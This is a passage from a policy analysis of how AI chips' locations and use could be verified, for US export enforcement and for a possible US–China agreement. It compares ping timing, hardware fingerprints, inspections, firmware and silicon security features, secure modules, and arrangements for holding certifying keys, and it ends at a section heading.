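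Country-level accuracy is often enough to catch smugglers. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Even a rough location would let it set aside those that are very probably in legitimate hands. Location is harder to establish near a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so if a chip's reply took more than 1.3 ms to reach a server on Taiwan's side after the server contacted it, timing alone could not rule out that the chip was on the mainland.

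IAPS separates this anti-smuggling problem from the general problem of locating a chip anywhere. An agreement with China would require solving the general problem, because the parties would need to match chips inside the country to declared sites. Landmark servers in Seoul or Singapore could not do this matching. The later design document says that China's national firewall and network layout may distort timings there, but treats this as acceptable because an exporter mainly needs to confirm that chips remain in permitted countries.

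A server network built for export enforcement would therefore be least accurate in the places where verifying an agreement might most depend on it. Adding servers is cheap, so this choice is technically easy to reverse. The political obstacle is greater, because China would have to let the United States place servers it trusts near Chinese data centers, and the United States would have to allow China to do the same.

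### Why the device key must stay in the chip

Timing measures the distance to whatever signed the reply. Suppose an operator moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in its place. The computer can forward each challenge to the chip, but the extra journey will show up as delay. If the operator has extracted the device key, the computer can sign the challenge itself and answer on time, so the chip could be anywhere.

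A badly designed host machine would create the same weakness without extraction. Most AI chips rely on a CPU to handle the exchange, and the later design document warns that the CPU must only relay signed messages. If the CPU could copy the AI chip's credentials or use them remotely, the two chips could be in different countries. Newer products that package a CPU and an AI chip together limit how far apart they can be.

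*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) says that the Nvidia system that holds the keys was not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, and that focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might recover a key. Few smugglers are likely to have such equipment, so pings are stronger evidence against ordinary diversion than against a state's deliberate deception.

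### Recognizing a chip by its fingerprint

Tee and Happel propose replacing the stored key with a hardware fingerprint, a pattern that comes from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, even chips of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used speed differences between the processing units of graphics chips (GPUs) to distinguish otherwise identical devices through a web browser.

Under the proposal, the verifier would run a fingerprinting program on each chip many times before sale, using a different random number, or seed, each time, and record the results. After sale, a server would send the chip a seed it had not used before and compare the chip's fingerprint and response time with the expected values. A cheater could not reuse an old answer because each seed produces a different fingerprint.

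The program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and the seed changes which threads take part and how long each one waits.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the registration record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

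This is a promising result for identification, but the program is far too slow to establish location securely. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A cheat who made it 1 percent faster would save 29 ms, which could hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognize that overclocking or better code might make the program that much faster. They have yet to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, or remain distinct across a much larger number of chips.

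Registration could also be slow. A daily check for five years would use up about 1,800 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, measuring each chip before sale would take almost 12 hours. Less frequent checks or a faster program would shorten this.

Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. It stayed stable through six hours of heavy use. They argue that tying the fingerprint to the timing evidence would stop a cheat from using a decoy elsewhere, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They compared fingerprints from two different GPU models, which are much easier to tell apart than two chips of the same model. Also, the location probes timed the host's network connection, so a machine in one country might answer them while a GPU in another produced the fingerprint.

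Fingerprints are attractive for rivals because neither side would have to trust keys installed by the manufacturer, but both would have to protect the registration records. MIT News (2026) notes that fingerprint schemes typically store secret information on a third party's server. If Washington gave Beijing its records for chips in China, a Chinese operator could use them to forge replies. Each government would therefore need to register the chips itself, using its own secret seeds, either before installation or during a supervised visit. Knowing a chip's internal design might also help the government of the chipmaker's country simulate the chip, so the method would not be entirely neutral.

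### How the other methods compare

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five groups of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, network topology and pings. As Tavenner reports, the researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four.

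Those criteria concern export enforcement. The table adds company certification, which the Act would allow, and asks whether a rival could repeat each check.

| Method | What it can establish | How a cheat might defeat it | Could a rival repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which machines are present on the day | Copied labels, dummy servers or equipment moved before the visit | Yes, if the host admits its inspectors |
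| Mail-in inspection | That the owner can still produce a chip | Bringing the chip back from elsewhere to send it in | Yes, if the owner will send it chips |
| Video inspection | What the camera shows | A staged room or AI-generated video | Yes, if it can direct the camera, but with the same weakness |
| Inventory tool | What the owner's software or records report | False entries or altered software | Only by auditing the records or the machines |
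| Company certification | That a company vouches for its chips | A false or careless statement | No |
| GPS | Position to within about 3–100 m | Fake satellite signals | Only with a receiver it trusts at the site |
| Network topology | Position to within about 50–500 m in cities, using radio beacons | False network readings | Only if it can obtain readings it trusts |
| Pings | A maximum distance from each server | Extracting the device key | Yes, from its own landmark servers |

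GPS is much more precise than timing, but IAPS says someone can fake its signals with equipment costing as little as $200. It also needs a clear view of the satellites, which a chip inside a data center may not have. Europe's Galileo satellites offer authenticated signals that would be harder to fake, and the later design document suggests using them near borders, though data center owners would have to install antennas.

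An inventory tool can also contain a ping system. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described how Nvidia's monitoring software would use a chip's confidential-computing features and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers to indicate which country the chip was in. Newsroom America adds that Nvidia confirmed the capability but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Commerce should judge such a product less by the label "inventory tool" than by whether the chip signs a reply and a server outside the operator's control times that reply.

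CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of pings and physical inspections and the number of diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is believable because pings are cheap. IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, whereas every inspection takes staff time and travel.

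That consistency is good evidence that an export agency with a small budget should begin with pings. It is weaker guidance for an agreement between rivals, because the simulation counts diverted chips, whereas governments might pay far more per chip to find one hidden cluster. Pings would also be less effective against a state that could extract keys. CSET itself says that pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

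Pings offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, Avellar notes, and a smuggler may divert chips before they are installed. Trackers can fill part of this gap, but smugglers may look for them. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* mentions a smuggling case in which, according to court documents, a conspirator told an accomplice to check a shipment for trackers. Someone can also take the chips out of the package that the tracker follows.

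Avellar suggests using pings to detect problems first, then sending inspectors or requesting a video inspection when something looks wrong. This seems the best arrangement for export enforcement. It would also give a later agreement two kinds of evidence that fail in different ways, since an inspector could find that a server was missing even if someone had used a stolen key to fake its pings.

### Which evidence a rival could gather for itself

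A second government can set up its own landmark servers. It needs secure places to put them, accurate clocks, a network route to the chip and the chip's public key. It can then calculate the chip's distance from those servers without relying on American measurements, but it still has to trust that only the chip holds its private key. Beijing could time a reply that seemed to come from a chip in Virginia and still suspect that an American agency held a copy of the key and had answered from a decoy.

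Commerce could lose this advantage if chips answered only a fixed list of American-approved servers, because they would not respond to a second government's challenges. Commerce could instead require chips to let owners authorize more servers. The original servers would still work, so export checks would be no weaker, and owners would decide who else could learn a chip's approximate location.

Another government can recalculate a chip's location from a record of the signed replies, their times and the servers' positions, but not from a report that says only that the chip is "in Malaysia". Alpay and Alpay recorded the public identifier of their measurements so that others could retrieve them and repeat the calculation. A suspicious government could repeat it with a more cautious assumption, such as 150 km per millisecond, although it would still have to trust whoever had recorded the times.

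Physical inspections require no trust in the chip. Inspectors can count chips made before a mandate, chips with broken or stolen keys, and chips China designed for itself, and they can find machines that are switched off. A ping system misses all of these unless the chip can respond and its operator lets it.

Inspection requires the host government to admit foreign inspectors to buildings that may contain commercial or military secrets, before anyone can rearrange the equipment. An export license can give American officials this right at a buyer's data center, but it gives Chinese officials no right to enter one in Virginia, so the parties would have to negotiate that access separately.

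Physical access also makes signed replies from chips more useful. An inspector inside a data center could disconnect a group of servers from outside networks and then ask each chip for a signed reply. A distant machine could not answer, so the inspector would not need to time replies precisely, and the operator could not pass the check with copied serial numbers. The operator could still defeat the check by putting an extracted key in a decoy on site, but inspectors could open a sample of the machines to look for decoys.

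A company's certification to BIS does not give a rival a comparable test to repeat, but Commerce could make it more useful by requiring companies to keep the inspection reports or signed replies that support it. A later agreement might let the rival examine those records, or at least check some of them against the chips.

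## Choosing between host software, firmware and silicon

The program that answers a location check can run on the server, in the chip's firmware or on a separate device beside the chip. It can also rely on circuits built into the chip for that purpose. A company can release new server software within months, but the server's owner can rewrite it just as easily. Circuits are much harder for the owner to tamper with, but they take years to arrive and nobody can change them afterward.

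Most systems combine these layers. A ping, for instance, can use software on the server, firmware on the chip and a key in the silicon. The choice depends on what the owner could alter at each layer and whether a rival would trust the parts the owner couldn't.

### Host software

A host agent runs under the server's operating system, so anyone with administrator rights controls it. The owner can stop the agent, remove it or feed it false readings without touching the hardware. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a guide to setting up the Fleet Intelligence agent, gives a single command that an administrator can use to uninstall it.

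Nvidia has published the agent's source code and describes the agent as read-only, meaning it collects data about the machine without changing its settings. A Chinese operator could check this in the code, which might ease fears of a remote shutdown. But publishing the code doesn't prove that an operator is running it unaltered. A rival should accept only the parts of an agent's report that the chip itself has signed, because relying on unsigned readings of power use or temperature means trusting the owner.

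Running the software in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the server's processor, would make it harder to falsify. The processor can then sign evidence of which software it loaded. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think this may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. They doubt it would withstand a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted physical access. It also wouldn't stop an operator from running other work outside the protected software.

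### Firmware

Administrator rights give a chip's owner much less control over firmware. Secure boot, the startup check that begins at the root of trust, accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older version. The owner could still decline an update or disconnect the chip, but a verifier would then see the old version number or receive no reply.

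An owner with physical access may also be able to interfere electrically with the chip as it starts, so that it accepts firmware the manufacturer never signed. Designers can make this harder, and NVIDIA says it added countermeasures in its Turing and Ampere generations, which preceded Hopper.

Firmware can also observe far more than a location check requires. Petrie and Aarne note that each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors, one of which has access to the whole chip, including its memory controllers. A firmware update could use these processors to add new kinds of verification to chips already in use.

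A rival would want to know what else such powerful firmware was doing, which is hard for outsiders to establish. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) relies on scattered sources to reconstruct how Hopper chips protect data, because public specifications were lacking. Beijing might accept evidence from American firmware if Chinese specialists had reviewed the code and each chip attested that it was running that exact version. Beijing would also need some say over who could sign the next update.

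### Silicon

An administrator can't rewrite circuits, and even an owner with physical access to the chip would need laboratory equipment to read or alter them. A root of trust designed for verification could keep its key away from the rest of the chip and run its checks on its own small processor. If it is built into the main chip, nobody can divert chips from the factory before the security part is added.

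But these protections work mainly against the chip's owner, so they would do little to ease Beijing's doubts about an American designer. Chinese specialists would find it harder to establish what billions of transistors do than to read source code. Baker and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to check that a scan of a chip's layout matches its published design.

Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the security functions in a separate block of the chip. The designer could publish that block's design without revealing how the rest of the chip works, and inspectors could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Spreading the functions throughout the chip might make them harder to disable, but would make an outside audit harder.

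### A secure module beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a FlexHEG as having a secure processor, called a guarantee processor, that would share an enclosure with the AI chip and check what passed between the chip and the outside world. It could confirm that the chip had followed an agreed rule and sign a certificate of compliance without sending out the data it had examined.

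Some versions of the guarantee processor could be retrofitted to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne favor building the processor into the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data center, because companies other than the chip's designer can make these cards. The processor could treat the AI chip as a black box and focus on its inputs and outputs.

Its position affects both what it can see and how much work it must do. A module that controls which chips may communicate has to encrypt their traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate the load for an H100, which can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, by assuming 75 operations for each byte:

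share of the chip's computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

The link to the wider network carries up to 128 billion bytes a second, so encrypting it would take processing equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting the faster links between neighboring chips would take about 3 percent, and encrypting traffic to the chip's memory about 11 percent. A module in the network card would need little computing power, but it could miss work that a few neighboring chips did among themselves. The module might also read the chips' memory, although a skilled owner may be able to falsify what it reads.

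Administrator rights should give the owner no control over a well-designed module. With physical access, the owner could try to open the enclosure or disconnect the module from the chip. The enclosure can respond in either of two ways:

- A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it.
- A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attempt and erases its keys or permanently disables the chip.

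Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify what chips have done, provided that nobody could tamper with large numbers of them unnoticed. Disabling the chip is necessary only when the module has to prevent forbidden uses. Drafters who want to keep mutual verification possible can therefore ask for tamper evidence and avoid much of the dispute over kill switches.

Rival governments could vet a small module more easily than a whole AI chip. They could publish its design, or install processors from three manufacturers and compare their outputs. With one processor from each side and a third from elsewhere, neither government could falsify a result alone, though a compromised processor might still disrupt the chip's operation.

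The enclosure is harder to get right. It must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single Nvidia B200, and technicians can't repair a broken chip without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. If each enclosure took days to defeat, a state might break into ten but not 10,000, so enclosures could still prevent a large violation.

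### What chips already in use can do

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, shows how much a mandate depends on earlier design choices. It monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On Hopper chips, the software has only unsigned readings from the host agent.

Hopper chips can be attested, however. In NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure for a single chip is the same on Hopper and Blackwell, and Intel (2026) lists both the Hopper H100 and the Blackwell B200 among the chips its own service can check. Those procedures apply to confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data while the chip processes it. Fleet Intelligence attests chips running outside that mode, and for that it needs Blackwell or newer chips.

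| Generation | Security features relevant to attestation | What Fleet Intelligence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | Encrypted firmware, and a way to revoke old versions | Not on the supported list |
| Hopper | Root of trust on the chip; attestation in confidential-computing mode | Monitoring only |
| Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Attestation outside confidential-computing mode as well | Monitoring and daily attestation |

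An Nvidia official gave a partial explanation in December 2025, saying that the location feature would come to Blackwell first because it had more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025). Nvidia was examining options for the older chips, but the general release of Fleet Intelligence still did not include attestation for Hopper.

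Hopper went on sale in late 2022, more than two years before Congress took up the Chip Security Act. If Commerce required Fleet Intelligence attestation in 2027, owners of Hopper chips would need either new software from Nvidia or permission to use another method. New software would not be enough for owners of older Ampere chips, because they lack the circuits for the on-chip root of trust and attested startup that Nvidia introduced with Hopper.

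A mandate could deal with this by setting different requirements for each chip generation. Commerce might accept audits for Ampere chips, attestation in confidential-computing mode for Hopper, and signed pings for everything newer. That would get the best available evidence from each chip, though the parties to a later agreement would have to combine evidence of very different quality.

### How long each layer takes

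Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gives a rough idea of how quickly a company can release host software. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it was developing the software, and by March 3, NVIDIA (2026) had published version 0.3.4 of the agent. Work had begun before the announcement, so development took longer than those three months. By the end of November, Nvidia was making the software compulsory for some customers.

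Estimates for adding a location check through firmware range from about six months to a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar lists pings among the methods companies could implement in about a year. Both estimates depend on the chip already containing the necessary key. James Petrie, a compute security specialist and former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that the key is already there and that the update would not take Nvidia much work (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

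Other firmware would take longer. Foster's original plan in 2025 also included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, which would be technically harder than locating them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Petrie and Aarne estimate that a FlexHEG that checks what chips are computing would take two to four years, as either firmware or a retrofitted module, and only if it proves easy to integrate.

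A major change to a chip's architecture takes two to three years, according to Transformer. Petrie and Aarne also cite three years from design to rollout, but note that Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules. They estimate that adding a feature to all the leading designs would take one to four years, depending on the size of the change and when each company can fit it in.

Even then, older chips remain in use. Drawing on Epoch AI's data, Petrie and Aarne estimate that after a new generation goes on sale, another 2.7 to 3.9 years pass before the old one stops being useful for frontier AI development. Together, the two stages would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work. For the second stage, Petrie and Aarne assume that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slowed, old chips would stay useful for longer.

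A separate module could arrive sooner because it needs far less computing power than an AI chip and doesn't have to wait for the next generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a module that attests location would take two to three years, with one to two years for development and another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips. They estimate two to five years for a version that can also examine what the chip is doing.

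These forecasts date from 2024 and 2025, and the work depends on funding. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed the mechanisms that treaties would most need, including on-chip metering and proof of how a model was trained, at the research and development stage.

### The Act's deadlines against two chip generations

Silicon features take so long to develop that the date when officials ask for one can matter more than the date when they require it. Suppose the signing date is December 31, 2026, as in the earlier timetable, and a chip designer launches a new generation every two years, each after three years of design work. Generation A goes on sale at the end of 2028 and generation B at the end of 2030.

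| Date | The Act | Generation A | Generation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Not yet law | Design begins | Not started |
| End of 2026 | Becomes law | One year into design | Not started |
| End of 2027 | Final rule due | Two years into design | Design begins |
| End of 2028 | First assessment of enhancements due | Goes on sale | One year into design |
| End of 2030 | Last date for requiring those enhancements | Two years on the market | Goes on sale |
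| September 2033 to November 2034 | Enhancements may be in force | No longer useful for frontier work | Has displaced older chips from frontier work |

By the time Commerce issues its final rule, generation A will be two-thirds of the way through its design. Officials will still be able to influence its firmware, but its circuits will be largely settled. Generation B is the first that can fully accommodate Commerce's requests, and its designers need those requests by the end of 2027.

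If officials wait for the first assessment a year later, the feature may miss generation B. The next generation would go on sale at the end of 2032 and would not displace older chips until sometime between September 2035 and November 2036. Asking a year late would then delay the feature by two years. If the United States and China signed an agreement in early 2035, most of the chips that mattered would have generation B's features, but only some would have a feature that missed that generation.

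The Act gives Commerce at most two years after an assessment to require the enhancements it identifies, but a new design takes three years in this example. A requirement at the end of 2030 could cover only silicon features that designers had already started to include. If design took two years, features from the first assessment could still reach generation B, but Commerce doesn't control how long design takes. Asking by the end of 2027 avoids relying on a two-year design cycle.

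Officials need to ask early only for things that an update can't supply later. For mutual verification, the main ones are:

- a device key that neither the server nor ordinary firmware can read or copy;
- a root of trust in a separate block, with a design that outsiders can study and compare with finished chips;
- protection against electrical interference during startup;
- support for updates that need more than one party's signature;
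- a clock and activity counters that the owner can't reset;
- a secure connection through which a separate module could check the chip's memory and traffic.

Nvidia's confidential computing, as Petrie and Aarne described it in 2025, blocks other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory. This protects customers' data well, but it would also stop a FlexHEG from reading that memory unless Nvidia changed the feature.

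Host software, report formats and the list of landmark servers can be settled later. The precise rules that the chip will check can also be settled later, as long as its security processor has enough spare capacity to run them.

### Software first, with requests for silicon

Low cost is one good reason to start with software and firmware. Avellar estimates that developing the firmware for pings would cost under $1 million and running landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even at the top of that range, the first year would cost about half a percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment.

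Software also covers chips that companies have already sold, and officials can change course if it works badly. CSET recommends a flexible start, which would let companies test their own methods before BIS decided whether to mandate one. Under a hardware mandate, companies would miss most of the lessons of such a trial, because they would have to settle the design before learning how operators tried to evade it.

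With software alone, though, a rival can rely only on what the silicon happens to support. The H100 shows how designers can build a feature into a chip for software to use later. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that Nvidia burned a unique key into each chip at the factory. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, software support for confidential computing followed in July 2023, and Nvidia formally released the feature with a later version of its software. Owners therefore gained a major security function on chips they already had.

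Features of this kind, often called hooks, do little until later software uses them. The argument against asking for them now is that nobody knows what an agreement would require, so officials might choose the wrong ones and have no quick way to replace them. The added circuits could also give attackers new ways in, although Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that this is mainly a risk with functions that can shut chips down, not with those that verify location.

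Cost is a weaker objection for AI chips than for cheap ones. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon said in the same article that embedding location tracking in a secure facility would have raised the cost of a microcontroller from $2 to $5. Infineon instead relied on a key installed at the factory. A few extra dollars would hardly affect the price of a chip that sells for tens of thousands, but redesigning and testing an advanced processor would cost much more than adding a key to a microcontroller.

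Many of the hooks would also serve ordinary customers. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, and Petrie and Aarne expect the market to develop tamper resistance for that reason. Stronger keys and safer startup are therefore reasonable to request even if no agreement is ever reached. The features a rival would need most, an inspectable root of trust and a connection for an outside module, are harder to justify commercially.

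The best course is to require software and firmware first and to publish a short list of requested silicon features by the end of 2027. The silicon features would have to be mostly voluntary, because the June 2026 amendment would not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Designers could decline a feature that proved impractical, but Commerce could encourage adoption by offering faster licensing for chips with the features, as the July 2025 draft envisaged.

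None of this would help with chips already in use or with those that China designs for itself. For them, a separate module is the main way to get strong technical evidence. Petrie and Aarne outline a program costing $10 million to $100 million to develop one for the leading AI chips, and a government could fund it without putting anything in a mandate. Installers would also need to find every chip and have temporary access to it. The committee's text lets Commerce decide whether to record the location and user of each exported chip. Rehman argues that Commerce should have to keep these records, partly because they could help verify a treaty.

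## Deciding who holds the keys

Hardware can protect a chip's device key from the chip's owner, but other parties could also misuse it. The manufacturer put the key there, and verifiers trust the manufacturer's claim that it belongs to a genuine chip. A mandate can keep that arrangement, give a government control of some keys, or let several parties share the job of vouching for chips.

### From the device key to the root certificate

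A valid signature shows only that the signer had a particular key. To connect the key to a real chip, the verifier follows a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who or what a public key belongs to. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* describes five certificates in Nvidia's chain. From the top down, they work roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia signs a certificate for its own root key. Nothing stands above this certificate, so the verifier has to decide in advance to trust it.
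2. With the root key, Nvidia certifies a key for the chip model.
3. With the model key, it certifies a provisioner, which gives individual chips their identities.
4. The provisioner certifies the public half of the device key, whose secret half Nvidia fused into the chip.
5. When the chip starts, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a separate attestation key. The chip certifies this key with its device key, then uses it to sign reports.

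The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an Nvidia server to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

For its switch trays, which are networking equipment, NVIDIA (2026) keeps the root key for signing certificates in a central service and the next key in the chain at its headquarters, while manufacturing facilities have their own keys for certifying devices. This limits how often anyone needs to use the root key, but a thief who stole one facility's key could still certify fake devices until the company noticed.

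### What a key holder could do

A chip could also depend on a license key, which authorizes its use. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would limit their own performance unless they periodically received a signed license. Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator could deliver the license by any channel, even to a chip with no outside connection.

| Key | Who could hold it | What a dishonest holder could do |
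|---|---|---|
| Device key | The chip, and anyone who copied the key at the factory or extracted it later | Impersonate that chip from another computer |
| Certifying key | The manufacturer and its facilities, or another authority | Vouch for a false chip, or revoke a real chip's certificate |
| License key | Whoever issues licenses, if the chip requires them | Slow or disable a real chip by withholding its license |

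A firmware-signing key could allow any of these abuses, depending on what the firmware controls.

Suppose the United States declared 10,000 chips at a site in Virginia. An American agency with a certifying key could replace 1,000 of them with certified decoys and run the real chips elsewhere. Chinese inspectors who relied on signatures would still count 10,000. The agency could do the same with copied device keys, but it would need a separate key for each chip it moved.

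Revoking a certificate wouldn't stop a chip from computing, but the chip's reports would fail verification. A state that was keeping its promises could then appear to have thousands of unidentified chips. Revocation might also interrupt confidential work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the GPU releases the keys for its protected mode only after the certificate chain passes.

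License keys carry the greatest risk of disruption, but they don't have to let a rival shut chips down. Baker and colleagues suggest letting a state issue licenses to itself from a small set of designated chips, while the rival monitors everything those chips send and receive. The rival would learn about every license but couldn't refuse any. The state could keep spare licensing chips in secure storage in case someone sabotaged the others.

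### Government-held keys and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while letting officials decrypt them during a wiretap. The government would keep a copy of each chip's secret key, an arrangement known as key escrow. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1993, recalls how the system worked.

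1. Two chips agreed on an 80-bit session key for a call.
2. Each chip prepared a 128-bit package for the government. It contained the session key, encrypted with the chip's own unit key, along with a 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
3. The chip encrypted the package with a key common to all Clipper chips and sent it to the other chip, which would not decrypt the call until it had accepted a valid package.
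4. Investigators who intercepted the call could open the package and read the serial number. Two escrow agencies would then each supply a share of the unit key. Combining the shares gave investigators the unit key, with which they could recover the session key and decrypt the call.

In 1994 Blaze found a way around the escrow while experimenting with a related device that the National Security Agency (NSA) had given him. The receiving chip lacked the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the package contained the session key. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. Users could find a package that passed by trying about that many random ones on their own chip. They could then use the strong encryption while sending investigators a useless package. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the number of attempts to about 4.3 billion.

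The flaw made the front page of the New York Times, but Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway. The government would have had to protect a growing database of keys that any spy would want. The NSA had designed the cipher in secret, so buyers couldn't judge its strength. Clipper also needed special hardware at a time when software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system, a telephone device that sold for over $1,000. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules, its main leverage, and companies could sell strong encryption without escrow.

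Device keys on AI chips serve a different purpose from Clipper's keys. Clipper's keys kept messages confidential, so the government needed copies of the keys to read them. A device key signs evidence so that others can confirm it is authentic, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. BIS could therefore verify the location of every exported chip without holding any device keys.

A government copy of the device keys would make the evidence worse, because BIS could then sign as any chip and nobody else could tell a chip's reply from one that BIS had made up. Even American prosecutors might have trouble using such evidence, since a defendant could argue that the government could have fabricated it. Commerce has no good reason to ask for device keys, and a rule forbidding officials to collect them would not hinder export enforcement.

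Clipper is a closer precedent for how foreigners would view a government-held key. Splitting each unit key between two agencies gave Americans some protection against a rogue official but gave foreign buyers much less, because both agencies belonged to the same government. If Commerce held the certifying key for AI chips, dividing it among several federal departments would likewise do little to reassure Beijing.

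### Splitting a key between rivals

In a threshold signature, each party holds a share of the secret key, and a minimum number of parties must act together to sign. They can do this without putting the whole key in one place. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies one such method.

A small example shows the idea. Suppose the secret key is 7, and any two of three parties should be able to sign. The shares are points on the line 7 + 3*x*:

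- Washington holds the value at *x* = 1, which is 10.
- Beijing holds the value at *x* = 2, which is 13.
- Switzerland, the neutral party, holds the value at *x* = 3, which is 16.

Two points determine a line, so any two shares are enough to find the key. From the first two, for example, 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. But the parties don't need to reveal their shares to sign. In this kind of scheme, a signature has the form

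signature = one-time number + message number × secret key

The message number comes from a calculation on the message and some public values. If it is 4, Washington and Beijing can sign as follows:

1. Washington picks the one-time number 5 and computes 5 + 4 × (2 × 10) = 85.
2. Beijing picks the one-time number 9 and computes 9 + 4 × (−13) = −43.
3. They add the results to get the signature, 42.

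Someone holding the whole key would have got the same answer with a one-time number of 14, because 14 + 4 × 7 = 42. The one-time numbers hide each party's share from the other. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. The parties also need to create the shares jointly, since anyone who handed them out would know the whole key.

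The choice of threshold determines who can cheat and who can obstruct. With *n* parties and a threshold of *k*:

- *k* dishonest parties can sign anything they like;
- *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block every signature by refusing to take part.

Under a two-of-three rule, Washington could not certify a decoy alone, but it could with Switzerland's help. Beijing might therefore insist that all three sign, which would give each a veto.

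A veto over licenses is far more dangerous than a veto over certifying new chips, because a party could shut down its rival's chips by refusing to renew their licenses. A veto over certification is tolerable because chips already in use would keep working. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a compromise for the rules that a FlexHEG would enforce. All the approving states would have to sign new rules, which might last three months, but a majority could extend existing ones. One state could therefore block a change without causing the current authorization to lapse.

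That proposal uses a separate key for each state. Separate signatures show who approved something, which would help in a later dispute. A threshold signature looks like one ordinary signature, so it suits software that expects a single certifying key. The same choice arises when several verifiers must agree on a verdict.

| Who holds the certifying key | What speaks for it | Main weakness for mutual verification |
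|---|---|---|
| The vendor | It already works, and a company caught cheating could lose customers | One company, subject to one government, can vouch for false chips |
| A government | Officials can be held responsible under domestic law | A rival would assume that intelligence agencies could use the key |
| Several parties together | No party can certify a false chip alone | The parties must negotiate membership, and some may be able to block signatures |

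Vendor-held keys are sufficient for export enforcement and by far the easiest to arrange. An agreement between rivals would need either the split arrangement or separate certificates from each side.

Neither would remove the risk of a copied device key. If a factory kept copies, someone else could still sign with a key that Washington, Beijing and Switzerland had all certified in good faith. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared data-center designs, describes a partial remedy. Caliptra, a design for a root of trust, can derive an identity key from the secret set at manufacture and a random value that the owner burns into fuses on delivery. Someone who copied only the factory secret could not work out that key.

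This would help a Chinese owner worried about an American designer. It would reassure Beijing less about chips in Virginia, where the designer and the owner would both be American and could combine what they knew. Chinese inspectors would need to supply the owner's value for those chips, or watch the chips generate it without revealing it. The inspectors still couldn't impersonate the chips, because they wouldn't have the factory secret.

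### The backdoor dispute of 2025

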